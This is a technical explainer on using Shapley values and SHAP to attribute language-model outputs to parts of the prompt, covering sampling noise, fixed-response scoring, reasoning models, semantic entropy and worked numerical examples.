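Beckers imagines a sampler that takes its seed from the time of day. If we ran it on Tuesday, the answer to "what if the prompt had been different?" could change when we add "and it had been Wednesday". The day has nothing to do with how the model relates prompts to responses, so an explanation that depends on it describes the software rather than the model.

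The shop example has the same weakness if the sampler picks the token whose range contains a random number, because the ranges depend on the order in which the tokens are listed. With "yes" listed first and a random number of 0.3, A receives all the credit, as in the earlier table. With "no" listed first, the same number produces a recommendation only from the full prompt, so A and B receive 0.5 each. The attributions differ even though every coalition has the same probability of a recommendation in both orders.

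Ravfogel and colleagues accept that a model's probabilities alone do not determine its counterfactuals, so the sampler must also be specified. They defend Gumbel noise mainly by precedent, because it fits an established model of how people choose between options. Chatzi and colleagues acknowledge that counterfactual stability may not suit every application.

Beckers shows that Gumbel-max adds assumptions beyond stability. In his example, three outcomes have probabilities of 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3 under the first prompt, and the second outcome occurs. Under a different prompt, the probabilities are 0.4, 0 and 0.6, so the second outcome is impossible and stability allows either of the others. Running the model afresh gives the first and third outcomes probabilities of 0.4 and 0.6, but replaying the Gumbel noise gives 0.35 and 0.65, a shift that nothing in the observed outcome justifies.

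If the company has logged its generator's state, that state still determines what its software would have returned for another prompt, which may matter for debugging. But someone who wants to know how the prompt influences the model should not get a different answer because an engineer reordered a list. For this purpose, Beckers's argument is convincing, and it supports explaining the expected payoff instead of a single replayed response.

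### Sharing noise to save samples

Shared noise can still be useful for estimating expected payoffs. It changes which responses occur together, but each coalition keeps its own distribution, so credits averaged over many sets of noise approach the same values as with independent draws. Corvelo Benz and colleagues show why the estimates can become more precise. When they compare the scores of two models, R and R′, the variances satisfy

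$$\mathrm{Var}_{\text{independent}}(R-R') = \mathrm{Var}_{\text{shared}}(R-R') + 2\,\mathrm{Cov}_{\text{shared}}(R,R')$$

If the same noise tends to help or hurt both models, the covariance of their scores is positive, so the difference between the scores varies less. This provably always happens when both models choose between the same two single-token answers and the sampler has counterfactual stability. Across standard tests of knowledge, mathematics and programming, sharing noise reduced the number of samples needed by up to 75%.

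SHAP values are also computed from differences, so they can benefit in the same way. In the yes/no version of the shop example, sharing one random number across all four coalitions reduces the variance of B's credit from 0.165 to 0.06, so the analyst needs 64% fewer draws for the same precision. The line with today's date received nonzero credit in 74% of experiments with independent draws, but with shared noise it always receives zero, because the chatbot gives the same answer with or without that line.

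Sharing noise does not always reduce variance, however, because a Shapley value combines several differences. The variance of A's credit falls only from 0.165 to 0.15. If the chatbot recommended the product half the time whenever A was present and never otherwise, sharing noise would double that variance, from 0.125 to 0.25. Both of A's comparisons would then give the same result, so the second would add no information. The analyst could use fresh noise for each comparison and share it only between the two responses being compared, but then, as with the plain variant, the credits might not add up.

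Sharing noise probably helps less with long responses, which diverge once a single token differs, as the stories of Lyra and Maeve did. It is also safe only when each response is scored on its own. Corvelo Benz and colleagues found that when people or models compare pairs of responses, sharing noise can change the ranking of three or more models, even with unlimited samples. A SHAP payoff that compares each coalition's response with a newly generated reference would carry the same risk, because sharing noise affects which responses are paired and the average payoff depends on that pairing.

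## Can one particular response be explained?

A customer who received one response from a shop's chatbot may want to know what in the prompt led to it. An analyst can investigate this by keeping the response fixed and computing how probable it is under each version of the prompt with parts removed, which doesn't require generating more text.

### Scoring a response instead of generating one

This method is fixed-response scoring. The analyst samples a response y once and uses the logarithm of its probability as the payoff:

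$$v_y(S) = \log p(y \mid S) = \sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p(y_t \mid S,\, y_1, \dots, y_{t-1})$$

Here S is the set of prompt parts that remain, T is the length of the response, and y_t is its token at position t. The analyst gives the model the shortened prompt followed by the response, then adds up the log probabilities of the response tokens, each given everything before it. Researchers call this teacher forcing because the model continues from the given token at every step, even where another token was more probable. One pass through the network can score the whole response because all the tokens are known in advance.

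Suppose the chatbot answers with a single token, and this customer received "yes".

| Parts present | Probability of "yes" | Logarithm |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.1 | −2.30 |
| A alone | 0.5 | −0.69 |
| B alone | 0.2 | −1.61 |
| Both | 0.8 | −0.22 |

The Shapley formula gives A a credit of 1.50 and B 0.58, which add up to 2.08, the difference between −0.22 and −2.30. Logarithms turn multiplication into addition, so we can read the credits as factors. A multiplies the probability of "yes" by about 4.5 and B by about 1.8. Together they multiply it by 8, from 0.1 to 0.8.

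Once the analyst has the response, this calculation is deterministic, so all four of Shapley's properties hold and a second run gives the same credits apart from rounding.

*Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* averages the log probabilities of the tokens instead of summing them. For a single response, this divides every credit by the number of tokens in the response, which doesn't change the ranking of the credits.

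### The classifier argument and the SHAP library

In *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, Molnar argues that a language model is a classifier and applies this to the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?", which splits into eight tokens. The most probable next token is "No", at about 36%, and the payoff is the logarithm of that probability.

For a longer response, Molnar repeats the procedure. He explains "No", appends it to the input, explains the next token without removing "No", and continues. A six-token response to an eight-token prompt therefore has 48 credits. Because SHAP credits are additive, the analyst can sum the six credits of each prompt token to get its credit for the whole response.

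The SHAP library includes tools for both cases. In SHAP's *Text to Multiclass Explanation*, GPT-2 continues the sentence "In a shocking finding, scientists discovered a herd of unicorns living in a". The library treats the 100 most probable next tokens as classes and explains each one. The payoff is the token's log odds, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is its probability.

The top candidate is "cave". Its log odds are −12.57 when the whole prompt is masked and −2.91 when all of it is present, so its probability rises from about 1 in 290,000 to about 5%. The final "a" receives 4.80 of the 9.66 difference and the "in" before it receives 2.87. The two tokens that make up "unicorns" receive 1.20 together. Most of the credit therefore goes to "in a", which makes a noun likely to follow and so would also raise the probability of "forest", the second candidate.

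SHAP's *Custom text generation and debugging biased outputs* scores a complete response supplied by the example's author, "They love their vodka!", to the prompt "I know many people who are Russian." The table shows how much the prompt raises the log odds of each response token, and how much of that change SHAP attributes to "Russian".

| Response token | Change due to the whole prompt | Credit of "Russian" |
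|---|---|---|
| They | −0.54 | −0.49 |
| love | 1.20 | −0.09 |
| their | 0.78 | −0.02 |
| vodka | 2.38 | 2.65 |
| ! | −0.87 | 0.18 |
| Total | 2.95 | 2.23 |

Replacing "Russian" with "Italian" lowers the nationality's credit for "vodka" to 0.78, and replacing it with "American" lowers it to −0.52. The example reveals a stereotype in the model without requiring any sampling. It also shows that a credit can be large when the response is unlikely, since even with "Russian" in the prompt, the probability of "vodka" at that point is only about 1 in 1,000.

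Log odds and log probabilities are nearly equal for improbable tokens but differ for probable ones. If a part of the prompt raises a token's probability from 0.99 to 0.999, the log probability rises by 0.009 and the log odds by 2.3. Adding up log-odds credits over a long response can therefore give great weight to tokens that were already almost certain, such as the second half of a familiar name. The total also doesn't equal the log probability of the response, so an analyst who wants to explain that quantity should use log probabilities from the start.

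The library also accepts a model that returns only text. In that case, according to the SHAP documentation, the scorer calls the model again for each masked prompt and uses a second model to approximate the log odds of the original response. The payoff then depends on newly generated text, so sampling noise returns unless generation is deterministic.

### Another sample would get another explanation

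These credits are stable only because the analyst has fixed one response. Another sample would have received different credits, but that doesn't make either set wrong.

Suppose part A of the prompt mentions a small budget and part B praises the product's battery. One response recommends the product for its price, and another recommends it for its battery life. Each has a probability of 0.08 when both parts are present. The probability of the price response falls to 0.01 without A and doesn't depend on B. The probability of the battery response falls to 0.01 without B and doesn't depend on A. Fixed-response scoring therefore gives A all the credit for the price response and B all the credit for the battery response. Both attributions are exact, and they differ because the responses depend on different parts of the prompt.

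Neither result explains why the customer received one response instead of the other. The two responses were equally likely given the full prompt, so the sampler's random numbers determined which one was sampled. To explain that outcome, an analyst would have to replay the sampler's noise and make the assumptions that replaying it requires.

The limitation is clearest when the customer receives an unlikely response. Suppose the one-token chatbot says "no", which it does 20% of the time with the full prompt. The credits are then −0.99 for A and −0.52 for B, which means that both parts made "no" less likely even though it was the response the customer received.

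The analyst can still compare two responses by using the difference between their log probabilities as the payoff. For the price and battery responses, A receives 2.08 and B receives −2.08. These values sum to zero because the two responses are equally likely, and their signs show which response each part favours.

Real explanations also vary with the text they explain. In *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2025), Admoni, Amir and colleagues had two small Llama models answer multiple-choice questions and then sampled five written justifications for each answer. They attributed the answer and each justification to the words of the question, using the log probability of the fixed text as the target. They compared the word ranking from the answer's attribution with the ranking from each justification's, on a scale where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation.

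Using LIME, the average correlation for the larger model on a set of common-sense questions was 0.05 for the worst of the five justifications and 0.32 for the best. With Layer Integrated Gradients, which uses the model's gradients, the range was 0.34 to 0.49. Some of the spread under LIME may come from its random perturbations of the input. Integrated Gradients has no such randomness, so its narrower range is better evidence that different justifications depend on different words. Admoni and colleagues did not run SHAP in this experiment because it requires too much computation, but the same issue would arise, since the target changes with the text.

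### The Attribution Contract

Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, argues that attributions for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst states what they explain. The "contract" is a list of five choices, whose initials spell SCOPE when the second is called conditioning and the last is called eligible features. SHAP's vodka example fits the list as follows:

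| Choice | In the vodka example |
|---|---|
| Score being explained | Log odds of each response token |
| What stays fixed | The response tokens before it |
| Output being explained | One token, or the whole sentence |
| Process that generates the output | One token at a time, left to right |
| Features that can receive credit | The words of the prompt |

The choice of which tokens can receive credit matters because a model's earlier output becomes part of its input. Nguyen illustrates this with a model that translates "The dog is black" as "Le chien est noir". If every token before "noir" can receive credit, much of it goes to "Le chien est", which makes a word such as "noir" likely to follow. If only the prompt can receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Both results are correct, but only the second helps a user who wants to know which English word accounts for "noir".

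Nguyen uses the term "self-attribution fallacy" for reading the first result as an answer to that user's question. Suppose a summary contains a false statement, and an attribution map gives most of the credit to the words just before it in the summary. The map only shows what helped predict the next word, so an engineer can't conclude from it that the source document played no part. To find out which passage of the document contributed, the engineer has to hold the summary's earlier words fixed and assign credit only within the document.

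Nguyen measured the effect on 120 factual questions, using OLMoE, a small open model, and answers of up to 16 tokens. When every token could receive credit, the model's own earlier tokens received an average of 29% of the total, ignoring sign. The question received 25%, the system prompt (the standing instructions) 10%, and formatting tokens the remaining 36%. Holding the earlier answer tokens fixed changed how the prompt tokens ranked by credit. The rank correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, and on average only about half of the top five tokens were the same.

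The choice of score mattered as much. Nguyen explained the same answer tokens using the raw score before softmax (the logit), the probability, and the log probability.

| Scores compared | Rank correlation of prompt tokens |
|---|---|
| Logit and log probability | 0.57 |
| Logit and probability | 0.62 |
| Log probability and probability | 0.47 |

All these measurements used Integrated Gradients, not SHAP. Integrated Gradients gradually changes the input from a blank baseline to the real text and adds up the gradients along the way. Its credits should add up to the change in the score, but on OLMoE they were often far off. The model sends each token to a few of its many subnetworks, and these choices switch abruptly along the path. With 200 steps, the median gap was 47% of the change in the score, or 17% when Nguyen held the choices fixed. Some of the disagreement between scores may therefore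 come from approximation error. SHAP subtracts payoffs it has computed, so abrupt switches do not stop its credits from adding up.

The choice of score can still reorder SHAP credits. With two players it can't, because the difference between their credits is simply v(A) − v(B), and a higher probability always has a higher logarithm. With three players, the difference between the credits of A and B is

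$$\phi_A - \phi_B = \tfrac12[v(A)-v(B)] + \tfrac12[v(AC)-v(BC)]$$

Suppose the probability of the response is 0.02 with part A alone, 0.01 with part B alone, 0.5 with A and C, and 0.6 with B and C. If the payoff is the probability, B gets 0.045 more credit than A. If the payoff is the log probability, A gets 0.26 more credit than B, because the log changes more between 0.01 and 0.02 than between 0.5 and 0.6. Two analysts using the same model, response and Shapley formula could therefore disagree about whether A or B mattered more.

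SHAP's text-generation tool avoids the self-attribution fallacy by default because it masks only the prompt. The fallacy can still occur in a conversation, where the prompt includes the model's earlier replies. Holding earlier tokens fixed can also hide the prompt's influence on later ones. If the chatbot's reply starts with "Yes", the words "buy it" may follow with near certainty whatever the prompt contains, so the prompt gets almost no credit for them. Its influence appears in the credit for "Yes", so the analyst has to add up the credit across the whole response to see it.

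### Averaging over other words

Fixed-response scoring still requires the analyst to decide what replaces a missing word. Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models*, let the model's own probabilities decide. Most of the team works at Argonne National Laboratory in the United States. Their score for the word at position μ of the prompt is

$$A_\mu = \log \frac{p(r \mid \text{prompt})}{\sum_{w} p(r \mid \text{prompt with } w \text{ at } \mu)\; B(w)}$$

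The fixed response is r, and w runs over every token in the vocabulary. B(w) is the probability of w at that position given the rest of the prompt, including the words after it. Language models predict each token only from the ones before it, so Shilpika and colleagues compute B(w) with Bayes' rule. They multiply the probability of w given the earlier words by the probability of the later words given the earlier words and w, then rescale the products to sum to 1.

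Suppose a customer writes "I need a cheap phone", and the response has a probability of 0.08. To keep the sum short, assume only three words could fill the place of "cheap":

| Word | B(w) | Probability of the response |
|---|---|---|
| cheap | 0.5 | 0.08 |
| good | 0.3 | 0.02 |
| new | 0.2 | 0.01 |

The weighted average is 0.048, so "cheap" scores log(0.08/0.048), or 0.51. If the customer had written "new" instead, its score for the same response would be −1.57, because a typical replacement would make that response more likely.

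The average is close to Lundberg and Lee's original treatment of missing features, but the Argonne score isn't a Shapley value. Like leave-one-out, it removes one token at a time from the full prompt, so the scores needn't add up to the total effect, and they can understate words that are each sufficient on their own. Computing Shapley values with the same averages would require removing many tokens together, and the number of possible replacements grows quickly. With a vocabulary of 50,000, there are 50,000 possible replacements for one missing token and 2.5 billion for two.

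A_μ also cannot exceed −log B(w), where w is the original word, because the average includes that word. If the context makes "cheap" 99% certain, its score can be at most 0.01, however much the response depends on it. Shilpika and colleagues found that tokens with scores near zero usually had few plausible replacements. They interpret this as a sign of a well-trained model, but the limit on the score would produce part of that pattern in any model.

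They tested the score on seven prompts and compared it with five other methods, including a gradient-based approximation of SHAP, on six small models. On tests of faithfulness, their score usually did better than the others or came close. Seven prompts are too few to establish a general advantage, and the method takes a lot of computation because it has to try the whole vocabulary at every position.

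Shilpika and colleagues also report that rounding causes small shifts in log probabilities. These shifts affect the score of any fixed response, but the effect usually stays small because scoring a fixed response doesn't involve picking tokens.

### Missing probabilities and different wordings

Fixed-response scoring needs the probability of a particular token under a changed prompt, even when that token is no longer likely. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* therefore assumes access to scores for the entire vocabulary, which many commercial services do not provide. Molnar lists GPT-5 and Claude among the models that return no log probabilities, while GPT-4 and Gemini return them only for the top few tokens. The token being explained may no longer be among those few when the analyst removes part of the prompt.

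Access to log probabilities can also change. In *Were Logprobs disabled for Gemini 3/3.1 in Vertex API?*, a thread on Google's developer forum, users report that log probabilities stopped working from one day to the next. On OpenAI's forum, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?* quotes an error message saying that reasoning models do not support them. In another thread there, *GPT-5.1/5.2*, a user reports getting them for the final output by turning reasoning off, but not when the output also had to follow a fixed format. These are users' reports about particular models, and newer models may behave differently.

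Molnar suggests that analysts without token probabilities can still test whether the model picks the same token when the input changes, though this detects only changes in the most likely token. Alternatively, they can compare newly generated text with the original. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* found that some of these text comparisons give attributions close to those from log probabilities.

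Even with full access, the method explains why the model used a particular wording, which may not be what the user cares about. Suppose the full prompt leads to "You should buy it" and "I recommend buying it" with a probability of 0.4 each. If the review is removed from the prompt, the probabilities become 0.1 and 0.7. The first sentence is now a quarter as likely, so a customer who received it would see the review given a lot of credit. But the total probability of a recommendation is 0.8 either way, so the review affected only the phrasing.

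Such effects are more likely in longer responses, since every choice of phrase adds to the total. An analyst can limit the payoff to the tokens that matter, such as a product name or a diagnosis, though the credits still depend on the fixed words before them. Explaining the meaning itself requires a payoff that includes every wording that expresses it, which usually requires averaging over many responses.

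### Models that reason before they answer

Many recent models write out a line of reasoning before their answer. The same prompt can lead to many different reasoning texts, so the answer's probability is a sum over all of them. *Variational Reasoning for Language Models* (2025) writes it as

$$P(y \mid x) = \sum_{z} p(y \mid x, z)\; p(z \mid x)$$

where x is the prompt, z is a reasoning text and y is the answer. This differs from the probability of the same answer when the model skips the reasoning. A single pass can compute the latter, or the answer's probability after one given reasoning text, but not the sum.

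Suppose the shop's chatbot now reasons before answering and has only two possible lines of reasoning. The first relies on the review and ends in "yes" 90% of the time, while the second ignores it and ends in "yes" 40% of the time. With both parts of the prompt, the chatbot takes the first line 80% of the time, so the probability of "yes" is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.4 = 0.8. Without the review, it takes the first line 20% of the time, and the probability of "yes" is 0.5.

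| Payoff | Both parts | Without the review | Factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| "Yes" after the first line of reasoning | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1 |
| The first line of reasoning and "yes" together | 0.72 | 0.18 | 4 |
| "Yes" after any reasoning | 0.8 | 0.5 | 1.6 |

Holding the reasoning fixed hides the review's influence, because the review affects the answer by changing the reasoning. Scoring the reasoning and the answer together exaggerates the review's influence on the answer, because the score also includes its effect on the reasoning. The analyst can't compute either attribution if the provider hides the reasoning text.

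Macar, Bogdan and colleagues observed this kind of indirect influence in a real model (*Thought Branches*, 2025). They gave a version of DeepSeek-R1 multiple-choice questions with a misleading hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the wrong answer at least 10 percentage points more common, and for each they chose a reasoning text that led to the hinted answer without mentioning the hint. They then removed the hint from the prompt, kept the first few sentences of that reasoning, and let the model continue 100 times. The more of the reasoning they kept, the more often the model gave the hinted answer, and the increase was usually gradual. An analyst who fixed the whole reasoning text and then removed the hint could easily conclude that the hint hardly mattered.

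Macar and colleagues argue that a single reasoning text is not enough to explain a reasoning model, partly because a model often restates a deleted idea. *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues, 2026) deliberately explains a single text. Its method, AttriCoT, removes one piece of the prompt or reasoning at a time and measures how the log probabilities of the later pieces change. It then fits a linear model to those changes, so its scores are closer to leave-one-out than to Shapley values. The number of passes grows linearly with the number of pieces, and the method does not regenerate any text.

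In tests on four open reasoning models and five sets of problems, Wei and colleagues found that AttriCoT's scores matched the models' behaviour more closely than those of the other methods they tried. They measured this with the same fixed reasoning texts, so the result does not conflict with the argument for resampling. AttriCoT shows which earlier steps made a given step likely, which can help a user who is reading that text. To explain why the model reached its conclusion, the analyst also has to consider the reasoning it could have written instead, because, as *Self-Consistency via Marginal Sharpening* (2026) points out, one sampled completion shows only one of the possible reasoning texts.

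The analyst can estimate the full sum by sampling many reasoning texts for each coalition and averaging the probability of the answer after each. This brings sampling noise back into the payoff. It also makes log probability a poor payoff, because the logarithm of a noisy average is biased downward, especially for coalitions where the probability estimate is least precise relative to its size. Using the probability itself avoids this bias.

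## Can the whole range of responses be explained?

To explain all the responses a prompt could produce, an analyst first has to decide which differences between them matter. Two responses may differ only in phrasing, or one may recommend a product while the other doesn't.

### Wording and meaning

Suppose the shop's chatbot answers the full prompt ten times, with different wording each time, and recommends the product in eight of the responses. The responses vary as much as ten responses can if each wording counts as a separate outcome, but they are mostly the same if only the recommendation counts.

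Semantic entropy measures the variation in meaning. *Semantic Uncertainty* (2023) introduced it, and Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, use it to detect answers that a model has made up. The analyst samples several responses, groups those that mean the same thing, and computes

$$H = -\sum_{c} p(c)\,\log p(c)$$

where p(c) is the probability of group c. An analyst who can't see the model's probabilities uses the fraction of samples in each group instead. The result is zero when all the responses have the same meaning, and it rises as they spread over more groups. In the example, it is 2.30 if each wording forms its own group and 0.50 if the groups are "recommends" and "doesn't recommend".

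*Semantic Uncertainty* puts two responses in the same group if a second model judges that each implies the other. In a check of 300 responses against human labels, this procedure was 92.7% accurate on one set of questions and 95.5% accurate on another.

The rule is strict, though. "The phone is cheap and light" implies "the phone is cheap", but not the reverse, so the two would be in separate groups. *Improving Uncertainty Quantification in Large Language Models via Semantic Embeddings* (2024) notes that an extra correct detail can split answers with the same core meaning. It instead compares embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent each text. *Embedding Semantic Entropy* (2026) also groups answers by their embeddings.

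No grouping method can determine which differences matter to the user. For example, if four of the eight recommendations cite the price and four cite the battery, counting the reasons as part of the meaning raises the entropy from 0.50 to 1.05.

### How different are repeated answers?

Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, measured how much models repeat themselves on open-ended prompts, such as a request for a metaphor about time. They sampled 25 models 50 times on each of 100 prompts at temperature 1.0, then compared the responses' embeddings using cosine similarity. In 79% of cases, the average similarity between a model's responses to the same prompt was above 0.8. Responses to unrelated prompts scored between 0.1 and 0.2.

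Those figures make the responses look more alike than they are, because any two answers to the same question share a topic and vocabulary. *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues, 2026) compared pairs of responses from the original study that answered the same prompt with different ideas. The median similarity of these pairs was 0.70 to 0.72, and 20% to 32% exceeded 0.8. Pairs in the original study exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so the models do repeat themselves, but less than the comparison with unrelated prompts suggests. Neither study has a human baseline.

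Schaeffer and colleagues also had a language model label what each response compared time to, which measures meaning more directly. In 750 responses from 15 newer models, 80.5% compared time to a river. But time was one of the least varied of their twelve topics. Across all twelve, the most common idea accounted for 48% of the responses that the labelling model could classify, and it failed to classify one in five responses.

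On these creative tasks, a model can express a few common ideas in many wordings. An explanation of how often each idea appears can cover most of the range of responses, whereas one tied to a single wording covers very little of it.

### Explaining a property of the response

The main way to adapt SHAP to varying text is to choose a property of the response and explain its average across responses. The property might be whether the model refuses a request, whether it recommends a product, what number it gives, or how positive it sounds. The average is the expected payoff, which the analyst estimates from several responses to each coalition.

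Wording differences that don't affect the property no longer matter, so a review that changes only how the chatbot phrases its recommendation gets no credit.

Explaining a single property still leaves out much of the range of responses, but the analyst can explain several properties. Suppose the chatbot's responses fall into three groups. The first four columns of numbers show each group's probability under each coalition.

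| Response | Neither | A alone | B alone | Both | Credit of A | Credit of B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recommends for price | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.05 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0 |
| Recommends for battery | 0.05 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.45 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Doesn't recommend | 0.90 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.20 | −0.50 | −0.20 |

The first two rows add up to the credits of 0.5 and 0.2 for recommending the product, as additivity requires. They also show that the review (B) increases recommendations only by making those that mention the battery more likely. Each credit column sums to zero, because a prompt can make one kind of response more likely only by making others less likely. All three rows use the same samples, so the extra detail requires no further model calls.

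Sampling is unnecessary if the answer is one of a few labels. Suppose the model must reply "negative", "neutral" or "positive", which the analyst scores as −1, 0 and 1. One pass through the network gives the probability of each label. If these are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6, the expected score is −0.1 + 0.6 = 0.5, with no sampling error. Shilpika and colleagues point out that these probabilities are easy to obtain when the analyst runs the model locally instead of through a chatbot or a vendor's service.

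If several labels start with the same token, the analyst has to multiply the probabilities of several tokens. Some probability may go to other openings, such as "I'd say". If the analyst rescales the label probabilities to sum to 1, SHAP explains which label the model picks when it picks one, but not how the prompt affects whether it picks one at all. If the application uses a temperature other than 1, the analyst must compute the probabilities at that temperature. A model that reasons before answering still requires sampling.

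### A simulated survey of households

In *Inflation Attitudes of Large Language Models*, Anesti, Hill and Joseph (2025) applied Shapley values to an average answer. They had GPT-3.5-turbo, an older OpenAI model, answer the Bank of England's regular household survey on inflation in place of real respondents.

Each prompt described a real respondent's age, income, housing and other characteristics, then gave recent price rises and asked how much prices had changed over the past 12 months. The model chose from a list of ranges, such as "risen by 13-14%", and Anesti and colleagues converted each choice to the midpoint of its range. They shuffled the options separately for each respondent, because the order can affect a model's choice. The survey dates were late 2022 and early 2023, when British inflation was near its peak. The model's training data ended in September 2021, so it had to rely on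 the prices in the prompt.

They first tested seven temperatures on the November 2022 survey. The table compares three of them with the real respondents.

| | Average answer (%) | Standard deviation | Unusable answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Temperature 0 | 10.83 | 3.80 | 0 |
| Temperature 1 | 10.25 | 4.54 | 0 |
| Temperature 1.5 | 9.11 | 5.58 | 49 |
| Real respondents | 8.68 | 4.77 | – |

The answers at temperature 0 vary because the prompts describe different people and list the options in different orders. Higher temperatures add random variation. They also lower the average answer, perhaps because the highest possible answer counts as only 15.5%, so randomness can lower a high answer by more than it can raise it. The expected payoff therefore depends on the temperature. In the February 2023 survey, adding the price information to the prompt raised the average answer by 7.58 percentage points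 at temperature 0 but by 6.71 at temperature 1.5.

Anesti and colleagues computed the Shapley values at temperature 0. Temperature 1.5 had matched the overall distribution of human answers better, but it produced unusable answers and weakened the relationships between each simulated person's answers about different years. Using temperature 0 removes most of the sampling noise, but it also means that the Shapley values explain the setting whose average was furthest from the survey's. The researchers averaged over different people, each with their own prompt, not over repeated responses to one prompt.

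The players were three price rises in the prompt: food and restaurants, energy, and everything else. Three players form only eight coalitions, so Shapley values can be computed exactly. A price rise that was absent from a coalition stayed in the prompt with a value of zero, which avoids broken sentences. The table compares these values with a naive measure that changes one price rise while the others stay at normal levels. The last column shows each price rise multiplied by its share of the official price index.

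| Price rise | Naive effect | Shapley value | Share of index × price rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Food and restaurants | 7.04 | 6.18 | 2.4 |
| Energy | 1.74 | 2.79 | 3.6 |
| Everything else | 2.10 | 1.76 | 3.9 |

Energy's Shapley value is 60% higher than its naive effect. The naive measure captures the effect of high energy prices only when other prices are normal, while the Shapley value also covers cases where food prices are high. Anesti and colleagues conclude that high food and energy prices reinforce each other in the model's answers. Part of the difference may come from the baselines, because the naive measure appears to hold the other prices at their long-run averages instead of zero.

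By both measures, food influences the model far more than its share of the index justifies. Households also give food prices too much weight, so here the attribution reveals a bias that the model shares with people.

The credits in the table add up to 10.73. The published total of 11.73 is probably a misprint, because the paper elsewhere gives an average answer of 10.76 for the same survey and temperature. For Shapley values, a small gap between the credits' total and the average answer is the payoff of the empty coalition, which was 0.07 here. Anesti and colleagues instead interpret the gap as a sign of inconsistency in the model.

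### What the average misses

Part of a prompt can change the responses greatly without changing their average score. Suppose a chatbot's opinion of a product is always neutral, with a sentiment score of 0. Adding the phrase "take a firm position" makes half the responses strongly positive (+1) and half strongly negative (−1). The average is still 0, so the phrase gets an attribution of 0, although it has changed every response.

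The analyst can detect the effect by using the variance of the score as the payoff:

$$v_{\text{spread}}(S) = \mathbb{E}\bigl[r(y)^2 \mid S\bigr] - \bigl(\mathbb{E}[r(y) \mid S]\bigr)^2$$

Here r(y) is the score of response y. The variance rises from 0 to 1 when the phrase is present. If nothing else in the prompt affects the score, the phrase gets a credit of 1.

Variance doesn't show the direction of a change, so it helps to look at the groups of responses as well. The phrase gets a credit of 0.5 for the probability of a positive response, 0.5 for a negative one and −1 for a neutral one. For a yes/no property with probability p, the variance is p(1 − p), so knowing the probability is enough to calculate it. In the original shop example, the variance is 0.09 with neither part, 0.25 with only A, 0.16 with only B and 0.16 with both. A gets a credit of 0.08. B, the review, gets −0.01 because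 it raises the variance by 0.07 on its own but lowers it by 0.09 when the customer's needs are present.

In practice, changing the prompt changes the spread of responses. Schaeffer and colleagues tried prompts that cast the model as a poet who avoids clichés or told it to avoid the metaphor that most models would choose. The most common idea fell from 48% of the classifiable responses to about 35%. However, the share of responses that the labelling model couldn't classify roughly doubled, and the number of distinct ideas did not rise significantly.

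The simulated survey shows a similar effect. In the February 2023 sample at temperature 1.5, the price information raised the standard deviation of the answers from 3.23 to 5.04. Anesti and colleagues did not divide this increase among the three price rises, though they could do so using the same eight coalitions. To separate random variation from differences between people, they would also need several answers for each simulated person.

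To estimate spread, the analyst needs at least two stored responses per coalition, because a single response always has a variance of zero. For n independent responses, dividing the sum of squared deviations by n − 1 instead of n makes the estimated variance correct on average.

Semantic entropy can also serve as the payoff when no single score captures the differences that matter, but the usual estimate is too low when there are few samples, because some meanings never appear. McCabe, Melamed and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Semantic Alphabet Size for LLM Uncertainty Quantification*, confirmed that the estimate is too low at the sample sizes researchers typically use, such as ten responses.

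The error carries over into the credits. Suppose a phrase increases the number of equally likely meanings from two to ten. The true entropy rises from 0.69 to 2.30, so the phrase's credit should be 1.61. With ten responses per coalition, the entropy estimates average 0.64 and 1.77, which gives a credit of only 1.13. Averaging repeated experiments doesn't correct this, because the estimated credit is too low on average in each one. The analyst needs more responses per coalition or a corrected formula.

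McCabe and colleagues offer such a correction, based partly on a method that ecologists use to estimate how many species they have not yet seen. If many meanings appear only once in the sample, others have probably not appeared at all. On a set of biomedical questions, their correction cut the mean squared error of ten-response estimates by more than half for all five models they tested. They measured this error against an estimate from 100 responses, since nobody knows the true entropy.

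### Uncertainty about a credit

The credit for variance measures how much a part of the prompt makes the responses vary. It is easily confused with the variance of a credit, which measures how much the part's estimated credit would change if the analyst sampled new responses.

In the example with the firm position, if the analyst draws one response per coalition, the phrase's credit for sentiment is +1 or −1 with equal probability, so its variance is 1. If the analyst averages 100 responses per coalition, that variance falls to 0.01. The phrase's credit for variance also happens to equal 1, but it stays at 1 however many responses the analyst collects, because it describes the model's behaviour and not the precision of the estimate.

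Chau and colleagues prove that the two quantities differ in general. When the payoffs are random, the variance of player i's credit is

$$\mathrm{Var}[\phi_i] = \sum_{S}\sum_{S'} c_S\,c_{S'}\,\mathrm{Cov}\bigl[v(S \cup i) - v(S),\; v(S' \cup i) - v(S')\bigr]$$

Both sums run over coalitions that do not contain i, and c_S is the usual Shapley weight. The formula accounts for whether each pair of differences that go into the credit tend to rise and fall together.

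The two quantities differ because variances do not subtract as averages do. The average of v(A) − v(∅) is the average of v(A) minus the average of v(∅). But if the two payoffs are independent, the variance of their difference is the *sum* of their variances, since noise in either one makes the difference less certain. The Shapley value of the variance instead subtracts one variance from the other.

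In the shop example with one independent draw per coalition, each weight is ½, so the variance of B's credit is a quarter of the sum of the four payoffs' variances:

$$\tfrac14(0.09 + 0.25 + 0.16 + 0.16) = 0.165$$

B's credit for variance was −0.01, which cannot itself be a variance because variances are never negative. The line with today's date has no effect on the responses, so its credit for variance is exactly zero, but its estimated credit for recommendations has a standard deviation of 0.28. An analyst who used credit for variance as a margin of error would treat that estimate as certain.

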